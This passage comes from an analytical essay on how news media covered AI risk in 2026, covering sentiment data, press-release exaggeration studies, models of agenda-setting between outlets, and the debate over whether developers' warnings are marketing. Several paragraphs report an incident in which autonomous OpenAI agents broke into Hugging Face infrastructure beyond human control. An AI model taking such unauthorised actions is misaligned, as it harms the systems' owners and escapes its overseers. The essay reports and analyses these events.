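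Journalists explained the sudden alarm in different ways. In the September 10 Axios article *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) described rapidly spreading fears of a technology that was underwhelming in daily use but on a terrifying trajectory. In the Futurism article *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) reported a Politico poll and presented the public as believing AI leaders' own claims that their technology could destroy humanity.

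In Hungary, the news site 444's *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* (2026) reported on a Pew survey of more than 42,000 people in 37 countries, in which a median of 37% were more concerned than excited about AI. The article noted that Pew had finished interviewing in mid-May, before the attack by OpenAI's out-of-control AI agents. It attributed the new prominence of AI fears to that attack and to the researchers who then spoke about threats to humanity.

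On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure that month. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026), an article on the public relations site Everything-PR about CARMA's report on the third quarter of 2026, describes this sequence. CARMA found that the story began as cybersecurity news and grew into a wider one about systems operating beyond human control. A warning in September about losing control of AI therefore reached journalists who already had a recent example. Nobody can tell from the September articles alone how much attention the warning would have received without that example.

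CARMA's report analysed 3,481 articles published from July to September by 500 leading outlets in 44 markets. In September, fear and concern made up 38% of the emotional signals in the coverage, and excitement made up 32%. It was the first time fear had been ahead in CARMA's series of reports. Both percentages are based only on the September articles, a fraction of the 3,481.

The figures for the whole quarter, as Doglu gives them, are less dramatic.

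| Share of coverage | Earlier | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 47% (January–June 2026) | 32% |
| Balanced | 12% (January–June 2026) | 32% |
| AI as an opportunity | 72% (2025) | 59% |
| AI as a risk or harm | 28% (2025) | 41% |

Most articles still presented AI mainly as an opportunity. If each article is given one label for tone, the share that was neither positive nor balanced fell from 41% to 36%. Mixed coverage, which presents a benefit and a danger together, replaced most of the lost positive coverage. The change began before the autumn. In CARMA's study of the first half of the year, signals of trust in AI had fallen from 35% of media coverage in 2025 to 26%, according to Marketing-Interactive, while public trust had risen from 26% to 30%.

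The technology journalist Karl Bode (2026) argued in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that the September coverage was a disgrace. He wrote that the press had spent weeks telling people that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. In his view, the story rested entirely on baseless remarks by chief executives and the feelings of one employee, Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for only four months. He criticised the New York Times for presenting Coxon's resignation as a brave rebellion that would change everything, and complained that no reporter had asked Coxon who he had voted for.

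Bode's strongest point is about evidence. The public can learn from a resignation that someone with inside access is worried, but it gets no test result that others can examine, and four months is a short time to judge a company. He also wanted journalists to write about other dangers, such as pollution, harm to workers and the automation of health insurance decisions. Allaham and colleagues found that earlier coverage most often dealt with subjects closer to these than to extinction, so Bode was partly objecting that developers and their former staff had displaced the press's usual concerns.

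Other parts of the criticism are weaker. A model could cause a catastrophe without being conscious, and Coxon's accusation of irresponsibility does not depend on machine awareness. Bode also writes that the technology industry persuaded the press to panic, although Coxon had accused two of the industry's leading companies. He argues that talk of doom makes products look powerful and draws attention away from executives' choices, which would hold even if Coxon were sincere. But his essay offers no evidence that Anthropic arranged or welcomed Coxon's publicity.

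Coxon's own message also changed as the story moved between outlets. On Fox News, he said that President Trump could be a great person to make a deal with China and agreed with Trump that predictions of climate doom were overplayed. Bode treats the interview as proof that Coxon was unreliable, but it could equally have been an attempt to make the warning acceptable to a conservative audience. Either way, people who first heard the warning on Fox heard it with a proposed remedy (a US-China agreement) and a political signal that readers of an article about corporate irresponsibility did not get.

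### Larger samples from health news

All four cases are famous, so they cannot show how often a developer's framing survives. Such a list would never include a system card that every newsroom ignored, or a warning that reporters summarised accurately and forgot. Famous cases can still disprove sweeping claims. Anthropic's wording reached a headline almost unchanged, so journalists do not always resist a company's terms. Most retellings left out OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was bad at copying itself, so publishing a qualification does not guarantee that reporters will include it.

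Measuring how often wording carries over into news stories requires many documents and an independent record of the facts. Health research offers both, because a university's press release usually describes a journal article that anyone can consult. For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (BMJ, 2014), Petroc Sumner and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the journal articles behind them, and 668 news stories about the same research.

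The researchers looked for three kinds of exaggeration: giving readers more direct advice than the journal article did, claiming causation when the study had found only a correlation, and applying results from animals to people. For each kind, they compared news stories whose press release contained it with stories whose press release did not.

| Exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not |
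|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| From animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

News stories were between three and nine times as likely to exaggerate when the press release had already done so. Journalists added some exaggeration of their own (last column), but much of the exaggeration in the news was already in the universities' material. Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated releases received more coverage, so a press office's wording could affect what journalists wrote without affecting whether they covered the study.

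Because the study was observational, the releases may not have caused the exaggeration in the news. A scientist might exaggerate to both the press office and a reporter, and the news story would then match the release even if the reporter never read it. The later randomised trial by Adams and colleagues tried to address this problem. Between the randomly assigned groups, 56% against 52% of news headlines matched the strength of the evidence. The difference was much larger, 60% against 32%, between releases whose final headlines matched the evidence and those whose headlines did not, but that comparison was not randomised.

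The trial therefore gives weaker support for a causal effect than the 2014 figures might suggest. But the trial's releases with more careful headlines and claims received about as much coverage as the others, so press offices did not seem to lose attention by stating their evidence accurately.

AI developers differ from universities in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. Few reporters look for a critic of a new diet study, whereas Marcus and others attacked the Mythos announcement within days. Hostile coverage makes a company's account of who is to blame and what should be done less likely to survive. For factual claims, however, reporters may depend more on a developer than on a university, because a system card is often both the press release and the only published evidence. ARC's transcript for GPT-4 and the British government's tests of Mythos provided a record for checking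 the developers' claims, as a journal article does in health research. Without such a record, neither reporters nor researchers studying the coverage can tell whether an exaggeration began in the newsroom or at the company.

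## Whether political closeness between outlets changes what is passed on

Newsrooms can also pick up an exaggeration from one another. A reporter who never opens a system card may learn about it from a competitor's story, and which competitors the reporter reads may depend on politics. If so, when one outlet covers a developer's warning, politically close outlets will repeat it more than distant ones. A warning about job losses that first appeared in a left-leaning newspaper would then reach many left-leaning readers and fewer conservative ones, even if the developer meant it for everyone.

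### Reasons for and against

Politically close outlets may pass on more of each other's stories partly because they share readers. An editor whose readers also visit another site has a reason to match that site's stories. *Illuminating an Ecosystem of Partisan Websites* (2018) mapped which websites sent the most visitors to each partisan site and found that left-leaning and right-leaning sites formed clearly separate groups. Journalists may also trust an ally's reporting enough to repeat it without much checking, and they may follow allies more closely because they agree about what matters. Hyperlinks offer some support for this. *Multi-view Models for Political Ideology Detection of News Articles* (2018) found that links among 59 US news sources formed clusters that corresponded to political ideology.

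But rival outlets also pay attention to each other. In the television coverage of COVID-19 that Budak and colleagues studied, CNN mentioned Fox News 75 times and MSNBC twice, while MSNBC mentioned Fox 168 times and CNN 25 times. Fox received 90% of these two left-leaning channels' mentions of cable competitors. Fox itself mentioned CNN 116 times and MSNBC 26 times. These counts probably overstate the attention paid to rivals, since a presenter has to name a channel to attack it but can repeat an ally's story without naming the ally.

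An outlet may also take up a story to refute it, which passes on the topic but changes the framing. *The agenda-setting power of fake news* (Vargo, Guo and Amazeen, 2018) found that fake news sites and partisan media influenced each other's choice of issues between 2014 and 2016. According to Social Science Space (2017), the researchers thought that news media had often adopted these issues to challenge false claims.

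Links also sometimes cross political lines. *More Voices Than Ever?* (2011) found that right-leaning American blogs linked heavily to left-leaning news outlets. The study counted total links, so left-leaning outlets may have attracted more because they published more. Blogs also link far more often than news outlets do, and bloggers may link to an article to criticise it.

News agencies sell the same text to outlets of every political leaning, so a story can reach a newspaper without a politically similar outlet publishing it first. The New York Post, for example, copied Reuters's sentence about the Anthropic ruling. Politics may still affect whether editors use agency copy and what headline they give it.

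### A measure of proximity

To test the claim, researchers need a number for political closeness. If each outlet has a position on a left-right scale, the proximity of two outlets is

P = 1 − distance / range

The distance is the gap between their positions, and the range is the length of the whole scale. P is 1 for outlets at the same position and 0 for outlets at opposite ends. A simple model then makes carry-over depend on proximity:

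carry-over from outlet i to outlet j = b + cP

Here b is the carry-over between outlets at opposite ends of the scale, and c is the extra carry-over between outlets at the same position. The claim is that c is greater than zero. If c is zero, political closeness makes no difference, and if it is negative, outlets take up more from politically distant outlets than from close ones.

In an invented example, the scale runs from −2 (left) to 2 (right), so the range is 4. An outlet at −1 raises the share of its stories that are about AI risk by 10 percentage points. Suppose b = 0.05 and c = 0.20. The table shows the effect on two other outlets.

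| Position of the other outlet | Distance | P | Carry-over | Rise in its share of risk stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.225 | 2.25 points |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 1.25 points |

The closer outlet takes up almost twice as much as the distant one, but the distant one still responds. Warnings can therefore pass between politically distant outlets even when c is positive.

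The model predicts the same carry-over in both directions, although a small site probably follows a national newspaper more than the newspaper follows the site. It is also sensitive to ratings that experts dispute. If a researcher moved Forbes from right of centre (1) to the centre (0), its proximity to an outlet at −1 would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and its predicted carry-over from 0.15 to 0.20. Researchers should estimate c separately for salience and for framing, because an outlet can adopt a rival's subject but reject the rival's account of who is to blame.

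### Television coverage of COVID-19

The COVID-19 study covered evening programmes on six US networks from January 21 to June 12, 2020. Budak and colleagues used software to find the 202,449 paragraphs about the disease in 4,589 transcripts, and compared the networks' coverage from March to May. They counted 834 words and phrases, grouped into 17 themes. The table gives the average cosine similarity for each kind of pair (1 is a perfect match).

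| Pair of networks | Themes | Words and phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Two broadcast networks (ABC, CBS, NBC) | 0.993 | 0.898 |
| One broadcast and one cable network | 0.973 | 0.851 |
| Two cable networks (CNN, Fox, MSNBC) | 0.988 | 0.939 |

Political closeness explains only part of the similarity in wording between outlets. CNN and MSNBC, both on the left, were the most similar pair, as their politics would predict. But the least similar pairs combined Fox with a broadcast network, although Fox is politically closer to the centrist broadcasters than to MSNBC. The kind of programme may matter more than politics, since the cable channels filled their evenings with long discussion shows, while the broadcasters' programmes were short news bulletins.

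For most pairs of channels, similarity rose as the pandemic took hold in March and fell after late April. By then, Democrats were talking more about public health and aid to workers, while Republicans were talking more about national unity, China and business. CNN gave more attention to health care, and Fox to international affairs and finance. Two left-leaning channels could have become more alike by quoting the same Democrats, even if neither channel's staff watched the other.

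The networks' themes also mostly changed on the same days. Identifying which network influenced which would require one to change before another, so this study is good evidence that their themes were similar but does little to show that themes passed from one network to another.

### Partisan websites and election news

In *Networks, Big Data, and Intermedia Agenda Setting*, Vargo and Guo (2017) examined how US online media connected issues with one another in 2015. They found that different types of media had very similar agendas and influenced each other. Partisan sites played a leading role, and the New York Times and the Washington Post were more likely to follow them than to lead.

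CU Boulder's *Legacy media giants give way to new and partisan outlets in agenda-setting* describes a study of 48 million articles and 2,760 news websites. The researchers grouped the sites by type, including traditional media, partisan sites and newer non-partisan sites such as BuzzFeed. Influence varied by subject. For example, the New York Times had the most influence on health care coverage, while the newer sites had more influence on social justice coverage.

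The results suggest that stories can easily leave partisan media, which is some evidence against a strict political barrier. But they cover partisan sites as a group, which included both Breitbart, on the right, and Daily Kos, on the left, so they cannot show whether left-leaning outlets mainly followed Daily Kos and right-leaning ones Breitbart. Vargo and Guo also warned that a story from a partisan site may lose its partisan viewpoint when other media take it up.

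Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) separated left-leaning from right-leaning sites in *Intermedia Agenda Setting during the 2016 and 2020 U.S. Presidential Elections*. They collected homepage headlines that named a presidential candidate from July to November of both years. The 2020 sample included 249 left-leaning and 233 right-leaning sites. They measured how closely the two sides agreed on which topics to connect with each candidate.

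Left- and right-leaning sites gave similar prominence to the same broad topics, even in an election. The correlation between the two sides was 0.991 in 2016 and 0.956 in 2020 for Donald Trump, and 0.902 and 0.869 for the Democratic candidates, Hillary Clinton and Joe Biden. The two sides differed most on scandals about the Democrats, which right-leaning sites covered more heavily.

The two sides agreed much less about particular words. In 2020 headlines about Trump, the correlation for words about his controversies was only 0.11. The equivalent figure for Biden was 0.76, because both sides often mentioned his son Hunter and a laptop. Political distance seems to have affected the details of a story more than the choice of subject, though the effect varied greatly between stories.

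To estimate c, however, researchers would also need to compare outlets on the same political side. If two left-leaning sites had a correlation of 0.96 on Trump topics, political distance would have made no difference. Chen and colleagues do not report these comparisons. They tested which side changed first and found that right-leaning media led on a few topics about Trump in 2020, but they warn against treating this order as proof of influence.

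### Newspapers and the parties their readers like

Politics can affect a message before any other outlet has covered it. *Partisan Bias in Message Selection* (Haselmayer, Wagner and Meyer, 2017) compared 1,496 press releases from six Austrian parties with 6,512 reports in eight daily newspapers during the last six weeks of the 2013 election campaign. Plagiarism-detection software reduced about 270,000 possible matches to 1,785 pairs, which people then read. A release counted as successful if a newspaper report the next day named its author as a speaker and dealt with the same topic.

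The researchers measured political closeness through the newspapers' readers. About 3,000 people said in a survey which newspapers they read and, on a scale from 0 to 10, how likely they were ever to vote for each party. The average score that a newspaper's readers gave a party ranged from about 1.5 to 5. Over that range, the estimated chance that the newspaper would use the party's release rose from 1.2% to 6.4%. News value had a similar effect, with the chance rising from 1.5% for a release with none of five newsworthy features to 7% for one with all of them. The features were a powerful politician, conflict, surprise, a topic that many parties were discussing and a topic already in the news.

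The two influences also strengthened each other. The researchers used a model of the odds of coverage, in which the effect of one extra point of reader support depends on the number of newsworthy features:

change in log odds = 0.0435 + 0.188 × number of features

With none of the five features, one extra point multiplies the odds by only e^0.0435, or about 1.04. With all five, it multiplies them by e^0.9835, or about 2.7. Newspapers did not print dull announcements from their favourite party, but they strongly favoured that party when it had newsworthy ones.

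If the same is true of AI, politics would matter most for striking warnings, which developers most want reporters to notice. But an AI company is not a political party, and most readers have probably never thought about whether they support Anthropic. The result would apply better after a public dispute such as Anthropic's with the Pentagon, when people had political reasons to like or dislike the company. Haselmayer and colleagues also expected weaker effects in the United States, where many local newspapers have no direct competitor.

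The Austrian study is about agenda building, since the messages went from parties to newspapers, but it also shows how newspapers can seem to influence each other when they don't. Two newspapers whose readers like the Greens will tend to use the same Green press releases, so their coverage will look alike even if their editors never read each other's work.

### Similarity and influence

The main difficulty with every study of political closeness is that close outlets have similar readers, sources and interests, so they may react alike to the same event without influencing each other.

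Suppose a government announces a law on AI and job losses. On Monday, a left-leaning website raises its share of AI-risk stories by 10 percentage points. On Tuesday, a left-leaning newspaper raises its share by 10 points and a right-leaning newspaper by 2. All three are reacting only to the law, and the newspapers are later because they print once a day. But a researcher who assumed the newspapers were following the website would estimate a carry-over of 1.0 to the left-leaning newspaper and 0.2 to the right-leaning one.

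Subtracting the average reaction does not solve the problem, because the newspapers rose by an average of 6 points, and the left-leaning one would still be 4 points above that average and the right-leaning one 4 points below. The Granger test would not solve it either, because the website did change first.

Some methods can overstate an outlet's influence. *When it Rains, it Pours* (2023) studied media storms, or sudden surges of coverage. Whenever an outlet covered a storm, the study credited influence to every outlet that had covered it in the previous two days. A newspaper that no other outlet read could therefore appear influential just by publishing early. The study also grouped national outlets by reliability instead of politics.

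Copied text is better evidence, because two reporters seldom write the same paragraph independently. *An Exploration of Verbatim Content Republishing by News Producers* (2018) mapped which outlets republished others' articles word for word. It found a mainstream community and an alternative one, with few connections between them, and smaller isolated groups that included partisan media. This main division is not the same as left and right. The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing site, copied from Fox News, which fits the claim about political closeness, but Infowars, a site known for conspiracy theories, copied from PBS and CNBC. Tracking copied text also misses outlets that rewrite a story, and two outlets with the same text may both have copied a news agency.

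In *Media Slant is Contagious*, Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues (2022) studied whether Fox News made American local newspapers more conservative. To separate Fox's influence from existing similarity, they used its channel number on local cable systems. People watch channels with low numbers more, and cable companies had assigned the numbers largely for reasons unrelated to local politics. Comparing towns with many and few Fox viewers would not have isolated Fox's influence, since conservative towns probably have both more Fox viewers and more conservative newspapers.

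To measure the newspapers' slant, they trained a model on speeches in Congress to recognise two-word phrases that Republicans or Democrats preferred. They then calculated the share of each newspaper's articles that leaned Republican, using 15.1 million articles that 718 newspapers published from 2005 to 2008. The archive supplied only the first 80 words of each article.

Where Fox's channel number was 11 places lower, the average household watched about 23 minutes more of it a month. That was 0.19 standard deviations of viewing. Newspaper slant was about 0.1 standard deviations more Republican in those places. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect of viewing on slant:

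0.1 / 0.19 ≈ 0.5

When Fox viewing was one standard deviation higher, a newspaper's slant moved by about half a standard deviation, or roughly 3.5 percentage points more Republican-leaning articles. The margin of error is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.8 standard deviations. The estimates were smaller, and one was not statistically significant, when the researchers averaged the articles' scores instead of counting Republican-leaning articles. Fox's channel number was unrelated to the newspapers' slant before the channel existed, which makes it less likely that a hidden difference between the towns explains the result.

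Widmer and colleagues think newspapers most likely became more conservative because Fox changed readers' politics and the papers then adapted to their readers. The papers do not seem to have changed mainly by copying Fox, since their stories about local schools and hospitals, which Fox did not cover, also became more conservative. The change also came several years after Fox arrived, as the channel's influence on voters grew.

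One outlet can therefore make another more like itself without passing on any particular story. In this case influence produced closeness, the reverse of what the model above assumes. If something similar happened with AI, years of Fox coverage of "woke AI" could change how a local newspaper described a developer's warning, even if its reporter took every fact from the Associated Press.

### Mapping influence without choosing a leader

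The network method of Stern and colleagues does not require a guess about which outlet leads the others, whereas most studies start by guessing one, such as the New York Times. They took 313,276 articles that 97 news sources published between May and December 2016 and used software to estimate how much each article dealt with each of 200 topics. They scored an article's tone as the number of words expressing excitement minus the number expressing anxiety, divided by the article's length. This gave them a daily record of each outlet's tone on each topic.

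The researchers then ran Granger tests on every pair of outlets, in both directions, and corrected for the large number of tests. If the BBC's past tone on Brexit improved predictions of CNN's tone, they drew an arrow from the BBC to CNN. This gave them a separate map of influence for each topic.

A related test compared the tone of each of the 97 outlets with the average tone of all the others, and every outlet led on at least one topic. The New York Times and The Telegraph each led on 13. Regional outlets often led on local events, as the Miami Herald did on the shooting at a nightclub in Orlando. Stern and colleagues concluded, contrary to Vargo and Guo, that elite newspapers still had more influence than others. Both results may be right, because one study measured tone and the other measured connections between issues, and they covered different years and outlets.

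The maps also contained tightly connected groups of outlets. After the researchers accounted for the total number of arrows, topics with more of this clustering had more varied tone. Different groups could apparently keep different attitudes to the same subject. The groups might be political, national or commercial, but the researchers did not test this.

Researchers could easily add political proximity by calculating P for each pair of outlets and checking whether arrows were more common between close outlets than distant ones. For AI risk, they could also measure the share of stories about a particular danger instead of general tone. But arrows would also appear between close outlets that respond to the same events at different speeds.

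### A simulation of 18 newsrooms

*Structural Dependence, Imitation or Herding?* (Yousuf and Habib, October 2026) investigates why outlets follow one another. The study covers 18 English-language outlets in Bangladesh, India, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria and South Africa. It compares their coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and two UN climate conferences with that of four leading outlets: the New York Times, the Washington Post, The Guardian and BBC News.

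The study first tried to remove the effect of shared events. For each issue, it counted the week's events, predicted coverage from that count, and subtracted the prediction from both the 18 outlets' coverage and the leading outlets'. The remaining ups and downs were still correlated, by an average of 0.38 in the three countries with the smaller economies and exports and 0.27 in the other three. Correlations between coverage of one issue and the leading outlets' coverage of another were slightly below zero. The adjustment accounts for the number of events but not their kind, so two outlets with a special interest in civilian deaths could still react alike to the same attack.

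An outlet that credited the news agencies Associated Press, Agence France-Presse or Reuters for all its foreign stories lagged the leading outlets on an event by about four hours less than one that never credited them. The study found no clear link between reliance on agencies and how much attention an outlet gave an issue or how it framed it. The timing result may not show that any outlet followed the leading ones, since agencies send stories to all subscribers at once.

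Yousuf and Habib then used a language model to propose which stories each of the 18 outlets would publish each day, and applied three rules to the proposals. Under the dependence rule, outlets filled their foreign news with agency copy. Under the imitation rule, they moved towards the leading outlets' choice of issues and frames. Under the herding rule, they became more likely to publish a new story as more outlets covered it. They ran each rule alone and in combination, 20 times each, and measured how much the results differed from real coverage that they had not used to set up the rules.

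With no rule, the average error was 1.00. It fell to 0.83 with dependence and 0.91 with imitation, and rose to 1.33 with herding. Dependence had the lowest error, but its advantage held in only 45% of the checks that resampled the outlets, short of the 95% the study had required. The dependence rule also had too strong an effect, leaving 17 of the 18 outlets with only agency copy. Its low error for timing came from two of the 52 combinations of outlet and issue. The study therefore reported the result as undecided.

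The simulation's rules did not include political closeness. A future simulation could add it by making each outlet more likely to copy a story from an outlet with a high P. That could show whether closeness is enough to produce the patterns in real news, but it would not show that editors choose stories this way.

### Political closeness and AI risk

No published study seems to have tested whether news about AI risk passes more easily between politically close outlets. The closest study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, compares coverage by American outlets with different politics but does not track stories from one outlet to another.

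Even its evidence on similarity does not consistently follow the left-right scale. In the share of articles on socioeconomic and environmental risks, right-centre sites differ from right-wing sites by 14.5 percentage points and from left-wing sites by only 3.5. A formula based only on political distance would predict a smaller gap with right-wing sites. If the five political groups are placed one step apart on a scale from −2 to 2, right-centre sites have a proximity of 0.75 with right-wing sites and 0.25 with left-wing ones. However, this comparison covers only one type of risk, and business publications dominate the right-centre group.

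Political closeness between outlets has therefore not been shown to change what they pass on about AI risk. A strict version of the claim, that warnings hardly ever cross the political divide, is very unlikely, since Time, NBC News and Fox all covered Coxon's resignation. A weaker version is plausible, because the election headlines suggest that political distance would affect how outlets word a warning more than whether they cover the subject. Even this is uncertain, because the Austrian results show that politics can also affect whether a newspaper uses a message.

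Exclusive stories would allow a better test. When the Wall Street Journal published its interview with Jain about Astra, other outlets had to get Jain's words from the Journal, at least at first. Researchers could collect many exclusives about AI risk from both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets and record which other outlets credited each story within a day.

Researchers would need exclusives from both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets to separate the effect of political closeness from that of interest in the subject. Suppose that, on average, 40% of left-leaning outlets and 20% of right-leaning outlets picked up an exclusive published by a left-leaning outlet. If the figures were the same for exclusives published by right-leaning outlets, the explanation would be that left-leaning outlets were more interested in AI risk. If they reversed, to 20% and 40%, closeness would be the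 better explanation. The exclusives would have to be about similar dangers, however, and developers complicate this by choosing which outlet gets an interview. A company might give a story about jobs to a left-leaning newspaper and one about China to a conservative channel, and each story would then spread among outlets that were already interested in its subject.

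## Who gains from coverage of AI danger

Developers choose who gets an interview based on what they expect to gain from the story. Critics say developers gain commercially from stories about danger, and call the warnings marketing. Defenders reply that the danger is real and that talking about it reduces public goodwill toward developers. A warning can increase coverage whatever its motive, so the dispute is mostly about how far journalists should trust the warnings they repeat.

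### The charge that warnings are marketing

Some critics say AI developers gain from coverage of AI danger because a frightening product sounds powerful. Olson (2026) calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in a Bloomberg column, *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*. Olson notes that Altman spoke of existential risk in 2023, and that he and other executives now talk more about AI destroying jobs.

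Warnings about job losses can directly help AI developers sell their products. Software that can replace an accountant is worth a good part of an accountant's salary, and a firm that fears falling behind has a reason to buy it. Financial Radars' *Anthropic, OpenAI Try to Ease Public Anxiety* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes Anthropic signing deals with consulting and software firms whose share prices had fallen on fears of automation. Warnings about extinction can help sales only indirectly, by suggesting that a model must be very capable, since no customer wants a model because it might kill people.

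Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls such messages "doom trolling". Newport imagines Ford publishing a polished report on the chance that its F-150 trucks will burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison illustrates the excuse about rivals well, but it works less well as an argument about marketing, because such a report would drive Ford's buyers away.

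*At the Frontier of Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt* (Kherroubi Garcia, 2026) traces the tactic of spreading fear to the computer industry of the 1970s. Gene Amdahl, a former IBM engineer working at a rival company, complained that IBM's salespeople planted fear, uncertainty and doubt in his potential customers. Microsoft later paid an estimated $275 million to settle a case over its treatment of DR-DOS, a competing operating system. In both cases the fear concerned a competitor's product. Kherroubi Garcia argues that AI developers have adapted the tactic by warning about their own products, so that the public sees them as the only organisations able to handle the danger.

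The DR-DOS case included internal memos in which Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives admitted the rival product was better. Kherroubi Garcia cites no comparable memo from an AI developer and infers the motive from public statements. One of these is the 2023 letter calling for a pause, which came from the Future of Life Institute, not a company.

The earliest AI example in Kherroubi Garcia's article is OpenAI's language model GPT-2. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced that it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications". It published a much smaller version at once, larger ones over the following months and the full model that November. Critics can point out that OpenAI released the full model despite its warning, and that Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company between the two events. Defenders can answer that OpenAI had no commercial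 product to promote, and that a cautious organisation would also have watched for misuse of the smaller versions before releasing the largest. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos seven years later could likewise be read as promotion or as caution.

Critics also say that developers want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode writes that executives try to scare lawmakers into passing regulation that the companies will write themselves, and that a lazy press helps by repeating whatever a chief executive says. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, quoted by Financial Radars, says every developer is trying to place itself "in the driver's seat" on regulation.

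The charge that large developers use fear to obtain rules that favour them makes economic sense. If compulsory safety tests cost $10 million a year, they take 0.1% of the revenue of a developer that earns $10 billion and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. But a law that exempts small developers removes that advantage, so whether the charge holds depends on the details of what each company asks for. Altman's reversal on licences for powerful models also counts against the charge, because it does not look like a steady plan to obtain rules through fear.

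The most serious accusation is that developers talk about the future to escape regulation in the present. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, begins with the American cigarette executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence that smoking was harmful by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have found a different way to avoid regulation, by directing attention to threats that have not yet appeared.

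Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly about timing. In early 2023, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the European Union's AI Act. Musk and other executives then signed the letter calling for a pause, but none of them paused. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement in a speech and seconds later praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. She went on to push for weakening the Act.

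This sequence does not show that the warnings weakened the law. Non-profits wrote both the letter and the statement, and the EU still adopted the AI Act in 2024. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked than that they had a secret plan. The article's comparison of official documents is more persuasive. An American government document from 2016 and a European one from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, but by late 2023 the European Commission's president was talking about extinction. The warnings probably contributed to that change, although ChatGPT had also given politicians a new reason to think about AI.

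### The case that the warnings are sincere

The argument that AI could cause human extinction is older than OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces it to work that Good published in 1965 and Bostrom in 2014. In this argument, AI systems improve themselves in an "intelligence explosion", become far more capable than people and pursue goals that prove lethal. El Louadi is sceptical of recent predictions of doom and has no evident interest in making developers look sincere.

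A company can still turn an old argument into a sales pitch. Better evidence for the defence is that many people with no AI product to sell make the same argument, including most of the Swedish academics who wrote about long-term risk and hundreds of the researchers who signed the extinction statement. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5% if AI reaches human-level intelligence. Companies employ some of these experts and fund others, so they are not wholly independent of the industry.

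Warnings also seem a risky way to sell AI to the public, because they may have contributed to hostility towards it. In a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026, 55% of Americans said that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier. In an NBC News poll, AI had a lower net favourability rating than US Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in August, Amodei agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but denied that developers' warnings caused it. He blamed decades of distrust in companies, governments and the technology industry. He thinks the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they have not yet delivered the benefits they promised. This answer weakens one of the arguments that the warnings are sincere. If they do little damage to a developer's reputation, its willingness to make them is weaker evidence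 of its motives.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to engage with AI policy, tested messages about AI. They reported that public concern rises when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, but that communication centred on extinction has not produced lasting mobilisation. Given their aim, they had no reason to play down a message that worked. A developer trying to frighten the general public would do better with other dangers. The researchers' argument is only about the public, and investors and officials may respond differently.

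Executives may also be sincere and still sound dishonest. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) notes that developers work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and with early data on later models months ahead. Their warnings are therefore often about progress that outsiders cannot observe. People who find today's chatbots unimpressive will suspect exaggeration, and those who believe the warnings will ask why companies are racing to build what their own executives fear.

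A company can have mixed motives for warning about AI danger and still be right, just as a seller of burglar alarms may be right about the risk of burglary. Conduct that costs a company money is better evidence of sincerity than anything its executives say. OpenAI gave up or postponed sales when it shelved Astra, which suggests that its safety standards were at least partly sincere. But the decision also brought a day of headlines about those standards, and only OpenAI knows how much money the delay cost.

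### Whether extinction stories distract readers

Sincere warnings could still divert attention from present harms. In 2023, an editorial in the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday" while AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 academic reply, noted that the question of extinction had by then reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. Neither piece settles whether hearing about one danger makes people care less about another.

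Hoes and Gilardi tested this with three online experiments involving 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned each participant to see five headlines with opening text about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

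Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, including immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the second and third studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The extinction headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third.

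The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The P value, adjusted for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
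| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
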